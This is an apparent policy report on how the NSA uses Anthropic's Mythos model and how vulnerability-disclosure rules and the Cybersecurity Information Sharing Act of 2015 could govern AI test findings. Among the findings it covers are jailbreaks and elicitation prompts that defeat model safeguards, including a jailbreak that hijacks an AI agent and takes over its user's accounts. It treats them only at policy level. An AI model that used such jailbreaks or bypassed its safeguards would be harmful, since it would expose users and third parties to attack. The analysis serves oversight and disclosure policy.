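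The NSA seems to have started with defence. It first ran Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and later began exploring offensive operations, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. The Microsoft work could have served defence or offence, because the Pentagon and many foreign governments run Microsoft software. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, the officials who described the work to Bloomberg did not disclose what Mythos had found or whether the NSA already knew of the flaws.

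In early June the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, helping it use and customise Mythos. Its sources expected the model to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* says these sources did not know whether the engineers were assisting with active operations, although its headline is more definite. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) treats offensive use as unconfirmed.

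The New York Times added detail in August, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials described the NSA's use of Mythos, on both US military networks and those of foreign adversaries, as "experimental". One recently departed official thought that shutting this work down would have been "unilateral disarmament". Senior NSA officials also argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's own systems. That argument has some support from a US official's account in June that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, 2026).

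| Claim | Where it comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations | Anthropic | Confirmed |
| The NSA has used Mythos | Unnamed sources of several news outlets | Well supported, though the terms are not public |
| The NSA tests US military networks with it | Officials who spoke to The New York Times | Reported, and part of the agency's normal defensive work |
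| The NSA looks for weaknesses in foreign networks with it | Officials who spoke to The New York Times | Reported as experimental |
| Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA | People who spoke to the Financial Times | Reported |
| The NSA has broken into a foreign network with it | No public account | Not established |

None of this shows that anyone diverted a test finding. Anthropic apparently agreed to the access, and if its engineers were at the agency, it could learn more about how the NSA used the model than a developer normally learns after sending CAISI a report. If the terms of access allowed offensive research, that research would not be a secondary use. If they allowed only defence, looking for weaknesses in foreign networks would be harder to classify, because the agency could describe it as studying what an adversary with a similar model might do.

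CISA, which has only a defensive mission, received full access to the model in June, about two months after the first reports that the NSA had it. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA still lacked clear guidance from the White House. The NSA, which has both offensive and defensive missions, could therefore start exploring the model's uses before CISA, the government's main adviser to hospitals and utilities.

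### What "access to all the models" could mean

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, made his remark about "all the models" at an intelligence conference in Bethesda, Maryland, in August 2026. Defense One reported that he described many conversations with the leading developers but did not name them, list the models the NSA used or say whether it had received an unreleased one.

"Access" could mean several arrangements, and a developer keeps much more control under some than others. The table includes the three forms that Defense One listed, plus open-weight models, which anyone can download.

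| Form of access | What the NSA could do | What the developer could see or stop |
|---|---|---|
| A service that the company runs | Send prompts, under the company's rules or agreed exceptions | The company can log prompts and end the service |
| A copy in a government environment | Use the model with classified data, including information about foreign targets | Little, unless the contract requires reports or puts company staff on site |
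| Testing the security of classified networks | Find weaknesses in US systems | The developer may never learn what the model found |
| Downloaded open weights | Anything the model can do | Nothing |

An operational unit would prefer to run its own copy of a model rather than use a company's service, because the company could learn from the unit's prompts which foreign networks it was interested in. Novotny told Axios that Cyber Command was building systems that could switch between models, in case its operators wanted to use a Chinese open-source one. Being able to switch weakens a developer's bargaining position only to the extent that another model is good enough. Senior officials insisted on keeping Mythos, which suggests that in the summer of 2026 they did not think any other model was.

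Kosiba's assurance that people will check whether the NSA follows the law refers to surveillance law and the agency's internal rules. Surveillance law mainly protects the communications of Americans and people in the United States. An analyst could follow it and still use a developer's jailbreak method to prepare an attack on a foreign ministry.

### A first look at code-breaking discoveries

The discoveries behind the NSA's December 2 warning about cryptography mattered to both of its missions, since a defender would want to replace the affected cryptography and a code-breaker would want to read messages that still depended on it. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government, according to a joint statement that Anthropic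 (2026) published on December 5. They added that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies told both the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress.

The NSA acted at least partly as a defender, since it issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected. But it had also asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered research on cryptography, and they did, according to a Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the agency was considering further rules, which would require US security clearances for researchers doing sensitive work of this kind and give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking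 finding. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

Some reasons for secrecy are defensive. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, and organisations need time to replace their encryption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". But Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies could do the same research. The pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, according to one of the sources. Some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the US government classified it.

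A first look would let the NSA learn of a weakness before the people who maintain the affected software. Before they found out, the agency could help plan the repair, read foreign messages that the weakness exposed, or both. The reported proposals would limit what companies may do with these findings, but not what the NSA may do with them. There is no public evidence that the NSA has exploited the weaknesses the companies reported. It is also not publicly known whether the agency's own code-breakers paused their research when the companies did.

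A developer could let the NSA see a finding first and still ask for terms. The NSA might agree to tell the software's maintainers within a fixed number of days and to record who in the agency had read the finding. The deadline would protect users even if the agency's code-breakers saw the finding on the first day, though replacing vulnerable software can take years. A stricter condition that only defenders may read the finding could exclude the people best able to judge how serious the weakness is, since those may be the NSA's code-breakers.

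### Whether any rule separates testers from users

No public rule appears to separate the NSA staff who benchmark AI models from the staff who use them for operations. Executive Order 14409 requires unspecified "use" protections for models that developers provide, and the unpublished framework may explain them. The NSA may also have classified instructions on the subject. The usual need-to-know limits may not help, because an operational unit planning to use a model could plausibly argue that it needs the prompts that worked best in testing.

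Complete separation would make the benchmark worse, because the testers need to learn from operational staff which tasks are difficult in real networks. Developers mainly worry about information going the other way, from the tests to the operational units.

A one-way barrier could allow for that difference. Operational specialists would contribute tasks to the benchmark, while the model's answers, the successful prompts and any new flaws would stay with the benchmark staff. The specialists would see only the final scores. They would find it harder to improve their tasks, because they could not see how the model solved or failed them. A few specialists could join the benchmark staff for a fixed period, followed by a cooling-off period.

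The director would still supervise both groups, so an outside inspector would have to check that operational managers did not get the restricted material through the director's office. To decide which models count as covered frontier models, the director would normally need only their scores and an assessment of how reliable the scores are, not a working attack on a router.

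## The Vulnerabilities Equities Process and AI safety findings

When an American agency learns of a software flaw that is not yet public, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret for spying, police work or attack. "Equities" are each agency's interests in the outcome. The NSA may want to use a router flaw to enter a foreign ministry's network, while the Treasury worries about banks that use the same model. The government first wrote the process down in a classified document in 2010, and the White House published a revised charter in November 2017.

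### The steps in the 2017 charter

The Equities Review Board has representatives from ten bodies: the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, plus the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The Defense Department's delegation includes Cyber Command and the NSA's defensive and spying sides. The board meets monthly. A White House official directs the process, and the NSA runs the secretariat, which circulates cases and keeps the records.

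1. **Submission.** The agency that has the flaw sends the secretariat a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. **Notice.** The secretariat tells every member agency within one business day.
3. **Discussion.** Agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, the agencies' experts meet within another seven.
4. **Vote.** If the experts cannot agree, the board looks for a consensus and otherwise decides by majority.
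5. **Appeal.** An agency that loses can take the case to the National Security Council.
6. **Disclosure or retention.** If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency tells the manufacturer, within seven business days where possible.
7. **Later review.** The board reconsiders each retained flaw every year until somebody discloses or repairs it.

The board can also choose an option between disclosing a flaw and withholding it. It can tell users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, restrict how agencies use it, or warn allied governments in secret.

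The charter lists questions for the board but doesn't weight them. Members should ask how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether owners would install a fix. To judge the value of keeping the flaw secret, they should ask how much intelligence or evidence it could provide and whether another method would work as well. They also consider the effects on American companies and on relations with allies. In a White House statement released with the charter, cybersecurity coordinator Rob Joyce defended keeping a few flaws for use against very capable adversaries whose actions might otherwise go undetected.

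### The exception for agreements

An agency can keep a flaw out of the review if a nondisclosure agreement or an arrangement with a foreign or private partner restricts what it may do with the information. The agency reports the flaw to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many such flaws each agency has. The details are in a classified annex. By contrast, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*, which dates from 2010 and was released in 2015, expressly covered flaws that companies and foreign allies had disclosed to the government.

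Contract terms can keep a flaw out of the process. In 2016, the FBI paid a contractor to open an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

An AI developer could trigger the exception by accident. Suppose the 14 router flaws found by the hypothetical CAISI tester reach the NSA under a testing agreement that forbids the government to disclose any finding. The developer wanted that clause to prevent leaks, but the NSA could cite it as a reason not to submit the flaws for review or tell the manufacturers. A safer agreement would add: "Nothing in this agreement prevents the government from reporting a flaw to the maker of the affected product."

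The charter also exempts flaws that security researchers or incident responders intend to disclose quickly. It does not count the misuse of a product's ordinary features as a vulnerability, which could exclude many jailbreaks.

### What is public about the results

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Zetter points out in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that it is hard to tell from a percentage without a total how many flaws the agency keeps. The percentage also doesn't show when the NSA disclosed the flaws, and current and former officials told Reuters that the agency often used a flaw for its own attacks before disclosing it.

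Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, used interviews, budgets and public records to estimate how many software flaws the NSA was keeping secret. He concluded with "moderate confidence" that it had dozens, according to Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016). Most of his audience at a hacker conference had expected hundreds or thousands.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 flaws disclosed to manufacturers or the public in fiscal 2023, the first year with an official count. The board had considered ten of them in an earlier year, so later reviews do lead to some disclosures. The count excludes flaws that agencies withheld, and the intelligence agencies do not track whether anyone fixed the flaws they disclosed. Counts for later years do not appear to be public.

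The process is also easy to change. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), a critic named Wilson welcomed the charter but warned that any administration could alter it "with the stroke of a pen". Six months later the White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator, the official who directed the process. The charter allows for a successor, but the government lost the person who had just made the process public.

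### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA used an attack called EternalBlue for more than five years, according to The Washington Post. It exploited a flaw in the file-sharing service of Microsoft Windows and let an intruder run programs on a computer without a password. NSA officials discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft, but the attack produced a great deal of intelligence, and they kept the flaw secret.

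In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, on April 14. On May 12, WannaCry, a program that encrypts files and demands payment, began using EternalBlue to spread between computers without any help from users. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England, it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts and led to some 19,000 cancelled appointments, which the British government estimated cost £92 million in total. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On June 27, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in an attack called NotPetya, which the White House estimated had cost $10 billion worldwide.

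WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft released a patch, so earlier disclosure would not have protected everyone. But if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, owners would have had years to patch their machines and retire those that could not be patched.

The Shadow Brokers published a finished attack, so nobody had to discover the flaw independently. eWeek's *Should Leaked Exploits Be Revealed by the NSA?* quotes the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver, who observed that officials had generally based disclosure decisions on the chance of independent discovery and now had to allow for theft. A thief may also take every flaw in the stockpile at once.

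### The arithmetic of keeping a flaw secret

If others have a chance *c* of finding a flaw each year, independent of other years, their chance of finding it within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *c*)^*t*. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in a private stockpile in a year. At that rate, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25%. That year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated that 15% to 20% of the flaws they studied were found again within a year. At 20%, the five-year chance is about 67%.

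The two teams counted different things. RAND checked how many of about 200 privately held flaws later became public. It would have missed a flaw that another government found and also kept secret, so its estimate may be too low. Herr and colleagues looked at duplicate reports about products such as web browsers and Android phones, which many researchers examine at the same time, often for rewards. Their rate may be too high for an obscure router, or for a flaw that an agency kept because it was hard to find.

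Theft adds to either rate. If we assume, for illustration, a 3% chance each year that thieves steal the flaw, RAND's five-year risk would rise from 25% to about 36%.

Faster discovery increases the risk further. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models AI as multiplying the rate at which people find flaws. At five times the usual rate, a flaw faces RAND's five-year risk every year. The table applies the different rates to a stockpile of 50 flaws, in line with Healey's "dozens".

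| Assumption | Found within one year | Found within five years | Expected finds a year among 50 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's rate | 5.7% | 25% | About 3 |
| Herr and colleagues' upper figure | 20% | 67% | 10 |
| RAND's rate, with discovery five times as fast | 25% | 77% | About 13 |

#### What AI did to the rate in 2026

Software maintainers saw many more duplicate finds in 2026. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, said its security list used to get two or three reports a week and now got five to ten a day, most of them correct (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said duplicate reports from different people now came in daily, which had never happened before. The kernel's documentation now warns that bugs found with AI surface among several researchers at once, often on the same day, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Lang (2026), an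 engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported duplicates arriving within the embargo period, the weeks when a finder keeps quiet so that maintainers can prepare a fix. For Samba, a file-sharing program, Bagnall (2026), in *Re*, estimated that perhaps a third of valid security bugs were reported more than once.

These figures probably overstate *c* for the flaws an agency would keep. The reporters used similar tools on public code, so they tended to find the same easy flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave other models the exact files in which Mythos had found six flaws. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Stronger models have appeared since then, and repeated runs also help. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), ten cheap models together rediscovered most of a set of AI-found flaws, although no single run did. None of the models found the remaining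 11, nine of which were in programs written in C, the language of much network equipment.

Public records suggest that even well-hidden flaws are being found more often. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined more than 300,000 vulnerability records. Disclosures more than doubled in 2026, and reports of severe bugs that had survived a decade or more in widely used code rose several-fold. Those long-lived bugs are the closest public equivalent of an agency's stockpile. The increase will be uneven, though. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) classes about 17% of recent vulnerabilities as types that AI is especially suited to finding, such as memory errors.

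A higher *c* weakens the case for keeping a flaw, because a rival may use it sooner and a defender may repair it sooner. The NSA can also replace a lost flaw more easily if its own models keep finding new ones. But the second finder is often a researcher who reports the flaw, in which case rediscovery leads to a repair rather than an attack. According to CyberScoop, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers found with AI's help in the first half of 2026, which is about the usual share.

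Disclosure is also risky because attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixes, and Bagnall notes that AI makes this easier. SecurityWeek cites a Verizon report in which organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were already using, and fully patched only 26% of vulnerabilities. Announcing a flaw in a router that hospitals almost never update could help criminals more than hospitals. The board could then choose its middle option and tell hospitals to block outside access to the login page before anyone announces the details.

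### The clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds

The VEP board meets monthly, so it cannot vote on every flaw that AI finds. If the more than 10,000 flaws attributed to Mythos went through the VEP in one year, the board would have to consider over 800 at each meeting. The government set up a separate clearinghouse to handle this volume, as section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, and said it was already taking in and ranking flaws (White House, 2026).

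The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. According to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), Gold Eagle checks AI-generated reports, removes duplicates and tells manufacturers through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. CISA has been moving its own cases to VINCE's successor, and CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* required reports to CISA after November 17 to use that system. An official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said models such as Mythos would also help search for flaws.

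Gold Eagle exists to get flaws repaired, so it presumes disclosure, whereas the VEP leaves open whether to disclose a flaw. Gold Eagle reports would probably fall under the VEP charter's exemption for flaws that finders intend to disclose quickly. The exemption would save time, but no board would then decide what the NSA may do with a flaw before the repair is ready, and the order sets no limit either. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists related open questions, including how long participants will keep findings to themselves and whether they may warn customers outside the programme.

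The wait could be long, because repairs lag far behind discovery. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, notes in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that maintainers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs on Anthropic's public dashboard. Until repairs arrive, one database holds many working ways into American systems. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that this makes it "a juicy target for adversaries" (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). Alex Stamos, a security executive, thinks the government should instead restore CISA's staff and let it do the job Congress gave it.

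### How Britain decides

GCHQ published its own equities process in November 2018. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first. Harder cases go to an Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, and then to an oversight committee led by the Centre's chief executive. The starting assumption is that disclosure is in the national interest, and at least once a year officials review any decision to keep a flaw secret.

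Defenders chair the British process, while the NSA runs the secretariat of the American one. But Britain's decision-makers come mostly from the intelligence agencies, and other departments take part only as needed. On the American board, departments that represent banks, energy companies and foreign relations have permanent votes. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the British process from outside. GCHQ exempts flaws that a partner with an equivalent process has already considered, so a router flaw that GCHQ received from the NSA might get no separate British review.

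### Which AI findings have a vendor

The VEP assumes that somebody can repair the problem. The manufacturer can repair the 14 router flaws that an AI model found, just as it could if a person had found them.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process fits jailbreaks less well, because a developer can repair its own service but not the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and the same jailbreak may work on other companies' models. If CAISI found a jailbreak for a Chinese open-weight model, it could tell the Chinese developer, which might fix the next version. But the NSA might prefer to keep the jailbreak secret and use it to study what the model can do for an attacker.

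Nobody can patch a general elicitation method such as the tester's prompt. Sharing the method with other developers would improve their safety tests, but it might also improve criminals' searches if it leaked. A capability result, such as "14 of 20 routers", also has no vendor to fix it. The charter's question about whether a repair is likely therefore has no useful answer for these findings, but officials can still ask which defenders need to know and how much detail would help an attacker.

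A warning without details may be the best available choice for a weakness in cryptography. The NSA's December 2 advisory resembles the charter's option to share only protective advice. The public record does not show whether the board considered the discoveries behind the advisory.

### A possible equities review for AI findings

A review designed for AI findings could keep the board but change what reaches it:

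- The tester sends a confirmed product flaw to the manufacturer within two working days, without a vote. An agency that wants a delay has to request it in writing, and the delay ends after 14 days unless the board extends it.
- A jailbreak goes to every developer whose current model it defeats. An agency can ask the board for an exception.
- For methods and capability results, the board decides who else should know, and uses tiered disclosure to limit the detail.
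- Members first see a short description, and get the full finding only if they need it to vote.
- CISA runs the secretariat.
- No operational unit may use a finding while the board is considering it.
- Permission to keep a finding secret lapses after 90 days unless a majority renews it.
- The board publishes yearly totals for each kind of finding, including those that agencies kept or exempted.

The short description matters because the existing process tells other agencies about a flaw while deciding whether to disclose it. The secretariat, which is part of the NSA, receives the full submission and notifies all participating agencies, including the CIA and the Pentagon. A developer that insisted on sending its findings through the VEP might therefore deliver them to operational units that would not otherwise have learned of them.

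The invented router test shows a weakness in the alternative. The manufacturers would have all 14 files within two days, while the NSA would see only "login flaws, network equipment". An intelligence officer who depends on access to a hostile government's network could not tell whether one of the repairs would cut off that access, so she would not know whether to ask for a delay. If CAISI named the routers, she could make a sensible request, but she would also have a list of targets. A cleared CISA official could compare the list with the NSA's current operations and alert only the officer concerned, but the NSA would resist showing those operations to another agency, with some justification.

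Automatic disclosure would also sacrifice intelligence that the present system might preserve. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and American researchers have found signs that China's intelligence service gets access to these reports. An NSA official could fairly object that China would keep its early access to flaws while the United States gave up its own. But reporting a flaw to an American manufacturer protects the product's American owners whatever China does, and the faster Chinese AI models find the same flaws, the less the NSA gains by waiting to report them.

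The 90-day limit would matter more as discovery speeds up. At a yearly rediscovery rate of 25%, a flaw has about a 7% chance of being rediscovered between quarterly reviews, compared with 25% between annual ones. The board would need to meet more often, though it would consider far fewer flaws than if every one required a vote.

The tester's prompt is the hardest case because it is a method, which the government can both disclose and exploit. With a router flaw, the government has to choose, because the NSA gradually loses the use of the flaw once the manufacturer repairs it. But CAISI could share the prompt with every developer's safety team, and the NSA could still use it to search for new flaws, as long as the agency had its own model without safeguards. A vote to disclose would improve the developers' defences, but only a separate purpose limit would restrict the NSA.

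## Use limits in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

A statute can bind all agencies, not only those that sign a contract. The closest existing American example is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under it, companies voluntarily send the government technical details of attacks and weaknesses, and federal agencies may use them only for purposes on a fixed list. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI.

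### How information moves under the Act

The Act covers *cyber threat indicators* and *defensive measures*. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a way of exploiting one, a way of defeating a security control, or an attacker's reconnaissance. A defensive measure is a technique or device that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a firewall rule that drops malformed login messages. The definition excludes measures that break into or seriously harm other people's systems without their consent.

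Suppose that an AI developer's own engineers, and not the CAISI tester, find a login flaw in a router. The file would then go through these steps:

1. The engineers check the file for personal information that has no direct connection to the threat. They must remove whatever they know to be personal.
2. The company sends the file to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) by email, through a web form or through Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system that CISA runs.
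3. DHS passes it to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Indicators that arrive through the automated system go out automatically, and DHS may delay or change them only in ways that all the agencies have agreed in advance.

Companies, state governments and foreign partners also belong to the automated system, and all of them can access any indicator in its public collection.

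Congress chose DHS as the entry point for political reasons. The FBI wanted companies to be able to report to it directly with the same legal protection, but Daniel (2025), in *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015*, recalls that the Snowden leaks made it impossible for Congress to authorise direct sharing with any police or intelligence agency. The Act also forbids the president to let the Defense Department, including the NSA, run a second portal. Even so, the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) lists the NSA among three Defense Department bodies that received indicators from the automated system in 2023 and 2024.

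### Whether the permitted uses include hacking

Federal agencies may keep, disclose and use the information "solely for" the following:

- a cybersecurity purpose, meaning the protection of a computer system or its information from a threat or vulnerability
- identifying a threat, its source, or a vulnerability
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm
- responding to serious threats to children
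- preventing, investigating, disrupting or prosecuting crimes that arise from those specific threats, and certain other crimes, including computer fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

The list of permitted uses does not include collecting foreign intelligence. It also does not ban breaking into computers, so the Act restricts an agency's reasons more than its methods. The Act does not authorise any intrusion either, so the NSA would also need legal authority from elsewhere. The table applies the list to the router file.

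| What the NSA might do with the file | Whether the Act permits it |
|---|---|
| Search Pentagon networks for the router | Yes, this is plainly a cybersecurity purpose |
| Enter a foreign ministry's network to read diplomatic messages | Probably not |
| Enter a server that criminals are using against hospitals, to learn who they are | Arguably, as identifying the source of a threat |
| Shut that server down | Arguably, as disrupting computer fraud |
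| Look for the same weakness in other makers' routers, then spy through those | The search arguably counts as identifying a vulnerability, and the Act does not clearly restrict use of the new flaws |

"Cybersecurity purpose" therefore rules out espionage for its own sake, but not every offensive operation. An agency could also argue that spying on a foreign hacking unit protects American computers, since the definition does not require immediate protection. Another provision preserves the defense secretary's authority to respond to foreign powers' cyberattacks with military cyber operations. The specimen clause for testing agreements is much stricter because it forbids entering any computer without its owner's permission.

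The Act does little about derivative use, as the last row of the table shows. Its limits apply to indicators provided to the government, so they don't cover the flaws that the NSA went on to find itself.

A company that suspected misuse could not sue under the Act. A House bill in 2015 would have made the government pay damages if an agency wilfully broke the privacy guidelines, but Congress left that provision out of the final law. The Act relies instead on audits, and on sanctions for officials who knowingly and wilfully break the rules.

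### What companies get in return

- **Protection from lawsuits** over monitoring their networks and sharing indicators. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) points out that it does not extend to operating defensive measures. When a company shares with the government, it generally has to use the DHS process to get this protection.
- **Limits on regulators**, who may not use the information to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. They may use it to inform general cybersecurity rules.
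- **Exemption from disclosure** under federal and state public-records laws.
- **An antitrust exemption** for companies that exchange indicators or help each other against threats.
- **Preserved rights**, because sharing does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege.

The 2015 Act was meant to reassure companies, but its exemption from public-records laws can also work against developers. The government cited the Act when it refused to release its AI testing framework, and this helped to hide the terms on which companies were submitting models.

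### What the reviews found

The inspectors general must report jointly to Congress every two years. In December 2025 they concluded that all seven agencies had used the information appropriately in 2023 and 2024, and they made no recommendations. The agencies reported no improper sharing of personal data and no known harm to Americans' privacy. GAO also found in 2025 that agencies had met the Act's requirements for sharing threat information and removing personal data.

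These findings are better evidence about privacy than about offensive use. The inspectors sensibly counted a use as appropriate if it served the intended purpose of mitigating a threat. They mostly interviewed officials and checked examples "as needed". For the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and Cyber Command, the published explanation is one sentence stating that several of its components used and passed on the information. The report describes no attempt to compare shared indicators with the flaws those agencies used in operations.

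The Act also requires a count of how often the government uses shared information in certain prosecutions, but the Justice Department does not keep one. Officials told the auditors that evidence in a case may come from several sources, so they could not attribute it to the Act alone. Senior prosecutors generally could not recall shared information ever serving as evidence. An inspector trying to trace an intelligence operation back to a company's report would have the same difficulty and less access to the evidence.

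Participation has been disappointing. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the DHS inspector general, gives figures for the automated system.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
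| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The totals swing so widely because they depend on very few contributors. One federal participant that had shared about 9 million items stopped in 2022 because of unspecified security concerns, FedScoop reported. In 2024, one cybersecurity company supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, while the Act was fully in force, so legal protection was evidently not enough to keep them. The inspector general blamed inadequate outreach by CISA.

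Justice Department officials told the inspectors that some companies also still worried about regulators and antitrust law, even though the Act addresses both. The automated system is only one channel for sharing threat information. Daniel counts more than 70 organisations through which companies and public bodies share it, over half of them founded since 2015.

### Critics and supporters

In 2015 privacy groups feared that companies would hand over customers' personal data and that police would use it for unrelated investigations. Senator Ron Wyden had warned that a sharing law without adequate privacy protections would be "a surveillance bill by another name". Congress responded by limiting the information covered to technical data and restricting how it could be used.

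Daniel argues that these fears have not come true, since no outside group has publicly identified a major privacy problem. He has a stake in the Act because he was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator when the administration helped draft it, and he now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members rely on it to exchange threat data. Still, the official reviews support him on privacy. Neither side was mainly concerned with foreign espionage, so a decade without a privacy scandal does not show whether the use limits would restrain an operational unit.

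Daniel also reports that some experts find the definition of "cybersecurity purpose" too narrow and want it to cover defence against the actions of cyber criminals. The change could help investigators respond faster but would also make it easier to describe an intrusion as defence.

### The lapses and the December 2026 deadline

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life because its powers were controversial. It expired on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown. On November 12, Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, changing only the expiry date, according to Inside Privacy. The Act lapsed again for a few days before the president signed another extension on February 3. That extension ran to September 30, 2026, and applied retroactively from the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends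 key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the next extension moved the date to December 11.

In early December 2026, the Act is in force but days from expiring. Thirty-five business groups want a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. Only the House version includes one, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The main obstacle is the chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, Senator Rand Paul. He wants a provision, largely unrelated to threat indicators, to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove speech.

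The lapses seem to have done less damage than the law's supporters predicted. Daniel told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is one informed person's impression. The inspectors' next joint report, due in December 2027 if the requirement survives, should cover the months of the lapse.

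Information the government received before an expiry date keeps its protection afterwards. A company that sent a file in October 2025 had no such assurance, because it could not know that Congress would later renew the Act retroactively. A developer cannot take back a jailbreak once it has shared it, so a lapse of even a few days would be a good reason to wait.

### Which AI findings the Act would cover

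The Act fits ordinary software flaws much better than it fits the other results of AI testing.

| Finding | Whether it is probably covered |
|---|---|
| Conclusion: the model can find login flaws | No, it describes a tool's ability and not a particular threat |
| Measurement: 14 of 20 routers | No, unless it identifies the vulnerable routers |
| Elicitation method: the tester's prompt | Doubtful, because it finds vulnerabilities but does not exploit them |
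| Jailbreak | Depends on what the safeguard protects |
| Specific flaw in a router | Yes |
| Access to the model | No |

A jailbreak counts as an indicator if it defeats a "security control", which the Act defines as something that protects a computer system or its information. A trick that hijacks an AI agent and takes over its user's accounts would qualify. One that makes a model write an attack on routers arguably would too, since the safeguard protects other people's systems. One that makes a model give instructions for making nerve gas would probably fall outside the Act, because the safeguard it defeats does not protect a computer. The definition of a threat also excludes actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service, which is all that some jailbreaks do.

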